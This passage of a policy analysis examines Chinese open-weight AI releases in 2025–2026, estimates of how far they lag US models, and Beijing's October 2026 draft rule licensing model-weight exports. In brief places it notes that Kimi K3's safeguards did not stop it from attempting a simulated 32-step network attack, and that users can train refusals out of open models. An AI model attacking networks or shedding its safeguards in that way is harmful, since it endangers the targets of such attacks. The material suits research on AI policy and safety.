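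Beijing would see the same numbers differently. The developer might want to avoid helping other Chinese companies, but Beijing has no reason to mind that. Its concern would be helping the trailing American laboratories, as it would in AI 2027. Beijing can also order the company to share the weights only with other Chinese laboratories, which the developer would be unlikely to do on its own. Those laboratories would then make 12 months of progress while the trailing American laboratories made 9. This resembles the collective in AI 2027, but China would lose some foreign users and influence. More people would also hold the weights, making them easier to steal.

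The result is sensitive to what the American laboratories already have. If they all had models that doubled research speed, publishing would give them nothing, and Beijing would have little reason to object unless the model was dangerous. If the Chinese model instead multiplied speed by ten and the others stayed at 1.5, keeping it would be worth

6 × (10 − 1.5) = 51 months

of extra progress over them. Few companies would give that up for users, and a government that understood the figure would be unlikely to let them.

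A developer would give up less by publishing a model after a delay. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that Chinese companies might sell access to a new model for six months and then publish the weights. With a multiplier of 2, the developer would by then have done a further year of research at the old pace, and with a multiplier of 10, five years. It could publish the old model and keep much of its lead, as FrontierAI does in the European scenario Take-off. The delay would do much less about misuse, because a model that could help someone make a virus could still do so six months later.

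## What Chinese developers released and withheld from 2025 to late 2026

From January 2025 to November 2026, Chinese companies published the weights of one strong model after another, and by the end some came out within weeks of American models of similar quality. But ByteDance kept its main models closed, Alibaba sold its biggest ones only through an API until August 2026, and the published models came without their training data.

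### The release record

The table covers the main models of eight developers. Most of its dates up to May 2026 come from the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. "Public download" means anyone can download the model's weights.

| Developer | Model | Launch | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | Same day | MIT licence |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Same day | MIT licence |
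| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | At launch | Public download |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (July version) | 25 July 2025 | Same day | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Withheld | API only |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | Withheld | API only |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | 12 August (9 days later) | Public download |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | At launch | Modified MIT licence |
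| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Same day | Modified MIT licence |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Public download |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July (11 days later) | Public download |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November (12 days later) | Public download |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | Same day | MIT licence |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | Same day | MIT licence |
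| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 16 June | MIT licence |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | By November at the latest | Public download |
| MiniMax | M2 | October 2025 | At launch | MIT licence |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | 16 March 2025 | 30 June (106 days later) | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.0 | November 2025 | Withheld at launch | API only |
| Tencent | Hunyuan-T1 | March 2025 | Withheld | API only |
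| Tencent | Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | At launch | Not valid in the EU, UK or South Korea |
| ByteDance | Doubao 1.5 Pro | January 2025 | Withheld | API only |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS-36B | August 2025 | At launch | Apache 2.0 licence |

DeepSeek set the pattern by releasing R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It also explicitly permitted training other models on R1's outputs. Alibaba published its Qwen3 family in April 2025, and Moonshot and Z.ai followed in July with Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

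The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, rated Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model as of November. CAISI still placed it behind the leading American models, but noted that more Chinese companies were building models near the top of the domestic field. DeepSeek released V3.2 and Z.ai released GLM-4.7 within the next seven weeks.

The lead among open models kept changing hands in 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June. A month later Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that this is almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 has. With this much competition, one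 company could have stopped releasing open models without much effect on what the public could download.

Z.ai's record also gives some evidence against the argument that investors will push Chinese companies to stop giving models away. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and published GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 in the following six months. Its shareholders had little reason to object to the releases, since by July its market value was about $65 billion, despite revenue of only $105 million in 2025.

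The delay between launching a model and releasing its weights is new for Moonshot and has been short so far. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised the full weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they appeared on Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site. For twelve days, customers could get the model only from Moonshot. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that "open-weight" described only an intention during this time, and that nobody outside the company could check its benchmark figures.

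### Alibaba's closed flagships and its change of policy

Until August 2026, Alibaba's releases were the best evidence that Chinese companies would withhold their strongest models as they caught up. Alibaba published the weights of many small and medium-sized Qwen models, but not those of Qwen3-Max, which has about a trillion parameters, or Qwen 3.6 Plus, which it began selling in spring 2026. This record supported Anthropic's statement in May that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary.

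Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 in July and ranked it second in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It had not yet published benchmarks or weights (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*). API access opened on 3 August. Alibaba charged foreign customers 24% of the price of Anthropic's Opus 5 for output and promised to release the weights the following week, according to the newspaper Zhejiang Daily (祝, 2026, *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源*).

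Alibaba kept the promise and released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes this as the first time Alibaba had opened one of its Max-class models. Two days later, Alibaba also published a 27-billion-parameter version, small enough to run on much cheaper hardware, according to 第一财经's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026), a notice from the business news service Yicai.

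Alibaba's hosted Qwen3.8-Max runs on the published model but adds business features that the company has not released. This one reversal doesn't show whether Alibaba will publish its next flagship, since it published Qwen3 and withheld Qwen3-Max in the same year.

### The companies that publish less

ByteDance is the clearest exception to open release. It has sold access to its Doubao models, which run one of China's most popular chatbots, through its own cloud without publishing the weights. It did publish Seed-OSS-36B, a much smaller model from its research division. ByteDance already has a huge audience at home and its own data centres, so it relies less than a start-up does on outside companies to spread its models.

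Baidu long argued that closed models were better, but changed its mind after R1. It launched Ernie 4.5 in March 2025 and published the weights for the whole family at the end of June. Ernie 5.0, announced that November, was again available only as a service. Tencent similarly sold access to its T1 reasoning model while publishing the weights for a compact one.

In 2025, the three largest internet companies on the list after Alibaba mostly held back their best models, and the companies that published theirs were mainly start-ups and DeepSeek. This fits the view that developers publish because they need users. It also means that "China publishes its AI" was never true of the whole industry.

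### What a published model leaves out

Even the most open of these releases left out things a rival would want. DeepSeek described R1's training method in a paper but did not publish the training data or the full code. Within days, Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to reconstruct the missing parts.

The parts that developers withhold have become more valuable. Z.ai attributes every gain in GLM-5.3 to post-training, in which a developer trains a model on particular tasks after it has learned from a huge body of text. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Moonshot likewise made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further on hundreds of kinds of work, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds at a task.

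Anyone who downloaded K3 in July therefore got the starting point for K3.1 Pro, but not the practice tasks, the programs that grade them or the chips to run it all. A well-equipped American or Chinese laboratory could supply these itself. Releasing a base model thus gives away more than its benchmark scores suggest, because the strongest laboratories can improve it, though a small company gets only what the developer chose to finish.

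According to Maier, Moonshot also measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Test results for its earlier model, K3, had given the company a reason to do so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, reports that K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

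The takeoff scenarios don't include this middle course, in which a developer weakens a model at one dangerous task before publishing it. Scott Alexander had expected companies to come under pressure to stop releases until they could prevent such misuse. If weakening the model works, they may not have to stop. But a determined user might train the skill back in, and other developers may not take this precaution. Z.ai, for example, advertised GLM-5.3's "emergent cyber capabilities" in the title of its announcement.

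Licences did not steadily tighten over the two years. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 came with the same permissive terms as R1. Moonshot's modified licence for K2 Thinking added one condition, requiring very large commercial products to display the model's name, so Epoch AI lists the model as restricted. It lists the later K2.5 and K2.6 as unrestricted. The main change in 2026 was the short period of exclusive sales before publication.

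### Downloads and use

Chinese developers overtook American ones in open models during 2025. In a Stanford analysis summarised by The Decoder, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American developers for about 16%.

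Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) attributes this position to a wide range of companies that build efficient models for others to adapt. It is uncertain whether their business strategies will work in the long term.

Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while a hobbyist may download it and never run it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the later models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow fast.

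Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was reportedly processing over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day by August 2026. OpenAI's API had handled half as much at the end of March. The comparison favors open models because the Fireworks figure is from months later, and Fireworks also hosts non-Chinese models.

A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributes their popularity to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and finds that no American open model competes on both price and quality. The committee's chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which cost billions of dollars to remove. They see the releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent,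 and think the strategy's money-making stage has begun.

The analogy with Huawei is imperfect because customers keep the weights they have downloaded, so they would depend on China only for the next version.

### How far the best open models trail

Most estimates put the best Chinese open models two to eight months behind the best American models on the market. Epoch AI measures the lag between open and closed models by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score. Its latest general estimate, dated 29 May 2026 in *Open-weight models*, is that open models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. An earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points.

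Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot published it on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had come out on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. Three days after K2.6's release, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than its gap with either model, so the average over several models is more reliable than the figure for any one.

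CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate task difficulty and model ability together, which puts models tested on different tasks on the same scale. GLM-5.2 scored at about the level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released just over six months earlier. On hacking tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released a little over four months earlier. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI found an overall lag of about eight months on nine benchmarks, two of which the developers could not have seen.

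The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). Raschka uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and counts the days from the first public closed model with a given score to the release of open weights that match that score. R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

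By that date nobody had published a better open model than K3.1 Pro, so its lag had grown from 64 days to 93 as time passed. The original lag would have been 52 days if Moonshot had published the weights at launch.

| Evaluator | Model or group | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks on one scale | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two of them held out | About 8 months |
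| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Public and private benchmarks | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

How GLM-5.2 compares with leading US models depends most on the choice of test. It beats Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions (91.4% against 90.9%) and on two of CAISI's three sets of school competition mathematics. All the leading models score above 90% on these tests, so the results no longer distinguish good models from better ones. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that requires a model to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%.

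*How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trail by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can deliberately tune their models for a public test, or its questions can leak into the training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

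How GLM-5.2 compares with Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview depends partly on the skill tested. SecureWorld reported that the two models were in roughly the same range at finding software flaws. In CAISI's test of turning a known flaw into an attack, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

For hacking as a whole, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's hacking scale, is six to seven months behind.

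Observers disagreed most about how far Kimi K3 trailed American models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a web design ranking. In the government institutes' simulated attack, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* estimates that it is at least four months behind overall, and more likely six. He thinks K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, partly because its scores come from runs at maximum effort, which use far more text than its rivals needed.

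Some reports give the gap between US and Chinese models in points or percentages, which can make it look smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. But a 3% gap may represent a few weeks of progress on a new test and half a year on one where every model already scores near the maximum.

A gap in points can also change quickly. At its launch in October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). New American models had come out by then, and Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in the index.

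The estimated lag between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 depends heavily on the starting date. AI 2027 puts R1 one month behind o1. Raschka counts 130 days, starting from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1.

Comparisons of models that the public can use miss the stronger ones that American companies keep in-house. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they launch new models at short intervals, so their unreleased models are less likely to be far ahead of their public ones.

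It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Raschka's figures fell from 130 days to 64 and the British institute's also fell, but Epoch AI's rose slightly, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and American action against distillation.

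Compute is the main reason to take that warning seriously. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). So far Chinese developers have made do with less. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth of the training compute of GPT-5, which came out five months earlier and scores about 2 points higher, though the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Mowshowitz finds K3 closer to the American models in post-training than in the more expensive first stage of training. If he is right, K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 improved in the part of training where catching up costs least.

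### Could any of these models speed up AI research?

The scenarios' arguments for secrecy apply to models that greatly accelerate research, so the release of an ordinary chatbot doesn't test them. Some models released in 2026 could do more than an ordinary chatbot. Alibaba reported a high score for Qwen3.8 on PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published AI research, in a comparison that included Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In an Alibaba demonstration, Qwen3.8 ran for about 16 days without help and built a working framework for AI agents.

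Moonshot had K3.1 Pro train a simulated human body to walk. Over 167 assignments, the model analysed results, diagnosed problems and changed the controller. The figure collapsed within seconds at first, but eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. When changing the reward didn't improve the arm movements, the model tested the simulator separately to find out why. This is recognisably research work, but companies choose their best examples for a launch.

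There is less independent evidence, and it is less favorable to Chinese models. METR measured a Kimi K2 model in November 2025 and found a time horizon of about an hour, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost nine months old. That lag is longer than most benchmark estimates for the same period, which suggests that Chinese models were further behind on long tasks than on short questions. GLM-5.2's result on PortBench in 2026 also suggests this.

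K3.1 Pro is the strongest candidate. It matches Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at the start of September, on the index Raschka uses. Anthropic's staff were therefore using models about this good, and probably better ones in-house, by the end of the year in which METR found a speed-up. If K3.1 Pro's usefulness for research is in line with its scores, it could plausibly give a laboratory the 1.5 multiplier that Agent-1 provides in AI 2027.

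Moonshot may have given away a model, K3.1 Pro, comparable to Agent-1, which Chinese intelligence considers stealing in AI 2027. The comparison is uncertain because it relies on inferring research speed from benchmark scores, and Moonshot's customers have much less compute for experiments than Anthropic does. Measuring how much K3.1 Pro speeds up work at Moonshot itself would reduce that uncertainty far more than another benchmark would. None of the published models is plausibly equivalent to Agent-2, which triples the pace of research, let alone Agent-4.

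### Forecasts the record contradicts, and those it can't yet test

Even on the private tests, open models lagged by less than a year, which contradicts Aschenbrenner's forecast of a couple of years. The short lag also weakens the reply to Dickson that assumes a one-year lag, provided that followers can keep up once a takeoff begins.

Anthropic's observation that Chinese companies were closing their best models was reasonable in May but out of date by August, although it still describes ByteDance. Kotasthane and colleagues suggested that companies might sell access to a model for six months before publishing it, but Moonshot and Alibaba waited less than two weeks.

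Yang Zhilin once argued that publishing a leading model would be irrational. His company's release of K3.1 Pro weakens that argument less than it may seem, because the model ranked second on a major index when it was published. No Chinese developer has yet had to decide whether to publish the best model in the world.

The forecasts of Chinese secrecy mostly concern choices like that one, so the releases of 2026 can't test them. In AI 2027, a strong reason for secrecy appears only in 2027, and in the European scenario Arms Race, Chinese companies stop publishing only in response to a secret American project. Take-off fits the record best, but its hardest release decision comes in 2029. Beijing could also end the releases much earlier and for other reasons, since it moved in 2026 to license the export of model weights.

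## Beijing's 2026 move to license the export of model weights

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft rule that would require companies to get a licence before exporting their most advanced AI models. The ministries treat publishing weights as an export because people abroad can download them. Companies would get a licence for such a release automatically, so little would change at first. But Chinese companies had mostly made release decisions themselves, and the rule would give the government a formal role.

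### From private talks to a public draft

By June, officials were talking to AI companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, describes meetings between the commerce ministry, the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered both open and closed models, including some that the companies had not yet released. Officials also suggested making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and limiting who could fund AI start-ups. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

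According to two of the sources, the officials feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to attack Chinese software. Washington had also just ordered Anthropic, in June, to bar foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable.

Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a 21 July Financial Times report that the commerce ministry was still consulting AI and chip companies. Industry participants reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and cause Chinese companies to lose foreign users, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

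Between the two reports, on 17 July, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) disputes some observers' conclusion that the speech committed China to open weights. Openness was the first of four principles in the speech, but the second was to keep AI secure and controllable. Xi has paired development with security since 2014, and Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

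Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories told visitors to WAIC 2026 that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models. This doesn't contradict the Reuters report if the talks concerned only later models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* suggests that the agreement on open weights may be less durable than the leaders believe.

The October draft would add 40 technologies (23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine) to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November, but the draft immediately required companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting anything on its list. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of the ministry spokesperson's answers, explains that companies must judge for themselves whether the duty covers them. The duty includes exports that they have begun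 but not finished.

Two developers had registered within a week. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, saying that both companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The next day, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered. According to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), MiniMax's registration covers the open-source release and foreign licensing of several models, including some it had not yet released.

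The word "cleared" is too strong, because registering an export notifies the ministry, while a licence gives the ministry's permission. But the post's reference to "rights" suggests that the two may be hard to separate in practice. The ministry also now learns about some models before the public does.

The draft had not become law by late October. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the ministries' notice and its annex in Chinese, found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the commerce ministry's pages on 28 October, and neither seems to have appeared by early December. The previous revision took just over six months, from a draft on 2 January 2025 to a final version on 15 July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At that pace, the new catalogue would appear in late April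 2027. Companies might get no further notice before it takes effect, because the 2025 revision took effect on the day the ministries published it.

### What the draft covers

The catalogue dates from 2001. Companies may not export the technologies it prohibits, and they need a licence for those it restricts. For all others they only have to register their contracts, as China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025) explains. The draft would prohibit 14 more technologies and restrict 26. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the existing list, notes that other laws cover how officials review restricted exports. Companies therefore can't judge from the catalogue how likely they are to get a licence.

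According to Token Runner, a large model would be restricted if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The size test would catch current Chinese models more easily than the compute test. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only about 95 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so the model would reach the compute threshold after

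10^26 / (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens.

Developers of such models have usually reported training on tens of trillions of tokens. The compute estimate leaves out some later stages of training, but a model of this design could still easily exceed the size threshold without exceeding the compute threshold. The Plateau, one of the European scenarios, also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, but its governments ban publication of models above it.

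Unlike the other two thresholds, the top-ten cutoff changes over time. A model that ranks eighth in October may fall out of the top ten by spring, and its developer could then publish it without a licence if it is below the other two thresholds. A model's rank can also be disputed, because rankings vary between evaluations and an unreleased model has no public ranking.

The draft would also bar companies from exporting models trained on "core data", the legal category for data most important to national security, and require a licence to export models trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would prohibit exports of technology for AI systems that write and modify malware, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced agents, which Token Runner describes as systems that can break a task into at least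 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. A system that automates AI research might well fit this description, but none of the thresholds Token Runner lists measures how much a model speeds up research.

The ministry doesn't count API access, apps, websites, online software or small models that run on a user's own device as exports of model technology. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is also exempt. The exemption for API access protects a large business. In June, Chinese models handled more text than those of any other country on OpenRouter, a marketplace for API access, according to Securities Daily's *中国AI大模型词元调用量连续稳居全球首位* (2026).

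New open-source releases still need a licence, but they qualify for automatic licensing, which the ministry describes as letting companies export almost as soon as they report. Automatic licensing also covers Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. China also promises extra support for exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding signatories and is based in Shanghai.

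### Kimi K3 and a stronger successor under the draft

The ministries name no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, passes the size test with 2.8 trillion parameters, as Chan (2026) points out in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Moonshot published the weights in July, so the exemption for public technology applies to them, but it probably doesn't cover the training data and methods that Moonshot didn't publish.

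Suppose Moonshot now has a successor with 4 trillion parameters and the best scores in the world, but has not released it publicly. The table compares what the draft would require for each model.

| What Moonshot might do | Kimi K3 | The unreleased successor |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Exempt, because they are already public | Automatic licence |
| Sell API access | Not an export | Not an export |
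| Run the model on its own cloud abroad | Exempt | Automatic licence possible |
| Install the model on a foreign customer's servers | Exempt | Ordinary licence |
| Sell the unpublished training methods to a foreign company | Probably an ordinary licence | Probably an ordinary licence |

According to the table, Moonshot would need only an automatic licence to release the successor to the whole world, but an ordinary licence to install a private copy for one foreign bank. This difference makes more sense if the ministries want to promote open-source releases and worry more about private deals that they can't see. If they cared only about keeping the technology in China, they would have set the stricter requirement for the worldwide release.

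The government could still stop the release by deciding that the training data included core data, which would move the model to the prohibited group, where automatic licensing would not help. It could also prohibit the successor if it were good enough at writing malware. The malware item covers a technology rather than general-purpose models, but it would be unclear whether a general model that can attack a network by itself falls under it. Moonshot has reduced the hacking ability of one model before publishing it, and the draft would give developers a legal reason to do the same.

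The ministries could also remove open-source releases from the list of cases that qualify for automatic licensing. This would require only a small change to the final catalogue or a later revision. The commerce ministry has said it will keep adjusting the scope, though mainly to drop outdated technologies. Moonshot would then need an ordinary licence for the successor. It could still sell API access, so a refusal would cost it less than a ban on all foreign sales.

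Whichever route officials chose, they would have to act before Moonshot uploaded the weights. Moonshot has recently sold access to its models for 11 or 12 days before publishing the weights. That delay would help officials, because outsiders test and rank the model during it, but it is short for a security review.

### Preparation to close, or support for continued release

The draft can be read as a sign that Beijing is preparing to close its best models. The talks in early summer were about restricting access. In May, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts had proposed keeping the most sensitive frontier models from public release or limiting them to domestic use, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Governments usually need a list, a reporting system and some experience with both before they can enforce a ban, and the draft supplies all three. *No, China isn't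 killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now.

The other reading is that Beijing wants releases to continue in an orderly way. The draft is much milder than the measures officials reportedly discussed in the summer, which included limits on closed models. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that some AI items had changed after the first version and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, as saying that in most cases export control doesn't mean an export ban.

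Moonshot's next release supports the second reading. The company launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the registration duty began. The model is a further-trained K3 and ranked second on a major index at launch, so it should meet at least one of the tests. Moonshot published the weights on the promised date. The wait for them was about as long as for K3 in July, before companies had to register, so the duty caused no visible delay. DeepSeek's registration suggests companies are being cautious, since its V4 has well under 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek may have registered because of V4's ranking, because of a larger model to come or to be safe.

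The trade dispute with Washington may also explain the draft, which appeared weeks after Xi visited the United States, where the two governments agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted by China Money Network, thinks the draft shows how fragile the truce is and that Washington may respond with its own restrictions. Beijing could offer not to restrict model exports in return for concessions on chips. The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and isn't aimed at any country.

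The evidence favours the second reading for releases in the next few months, but it is a much weaker guide to what Beijing would do near AGI. The government gives up almost nothing by licensing exports automatically while Chinese models trail American ones, and officials could end automatic licensing once a model seemed too valuable or dangerous to give away. The draft is consistent with a plan to keep Chinese models open for good, but also with a plan to close them in 2028. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a solar executive who describes the strategy as opening up mature technology while protecting advanced technology. Applied to AI, that would mean publishing models until they reached the frontier.

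Kotasthane and colleagues expected limits on open-weight releases only from late 2028. Beijing gained the legal power to impose them about two years earlier, but it hasn't yet used that power to refuse a release.

### What could change Beijing's mind

Webster's August article, written before the draft appeared, suggests when officials might refuse a license. He reasons that Beijing could already have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, by law or by other means, so officials must have found the risk acceptable. He expects them to step in only when a danger they can't reduce outweighs China's gains in money and reputation.

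Many foreigners think first of a political danger, that dissidents could use an open model to get around censorship. Webster considers this an unlikely trigger. The state already watches the platforms where people would have to organise, Chinese developers build some political limits into the weights, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

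He takes hacking more seriously. A public Chinese model as capable as Mythos could help criminals attack Chinese systems, and if someone used it to cause a disaster abroad, China might face blame as it did over Covid. But he doubts that any particular capability would be decisive. China's networks were already vulnerable to American spies, who don't need a Chinese model. An attacker also needs skilled people and a lot of computing power, as Anthropic had when it used Mythos to find old vulnerabilities. A better open model would leave Beijing much worse off only if some group already had the skill, the chips and the wish to attack China, and lacked only the model. Kokotajlo made nearly the same argument about biological weapons in his reply to Dickson.

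The October draft suggests that officials worry about hacking somewhat more than Webster's argument implies. When the commerce ministry explained why it wanted to control AI technologies, its main example was malware that could attack critical infrastructure.

Even a safe laboratory demonstration that AI could help design a pathogen might also prompt new controls. Webster notes that officials could respond without ending open releases, for example by requiring developers to remove dangerous information from the training data or teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Removing the information would work better for open models, because users can train refusals away.

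Finally, Webster argues that a country close behind the leader can watch what goes wrong in the leading country. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind, Americans will probably encounter a new danger first, and Beijing will have time to block the next release or ask for specific safeguards. This is a good reason for officials to be relaxed now, but it depends on the lag and on what the Americans disclose. By one index, the lag was only about two months when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. If an American company kept a dangerous model in-house, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, China might hear nothing about an accident unless it had spies there.

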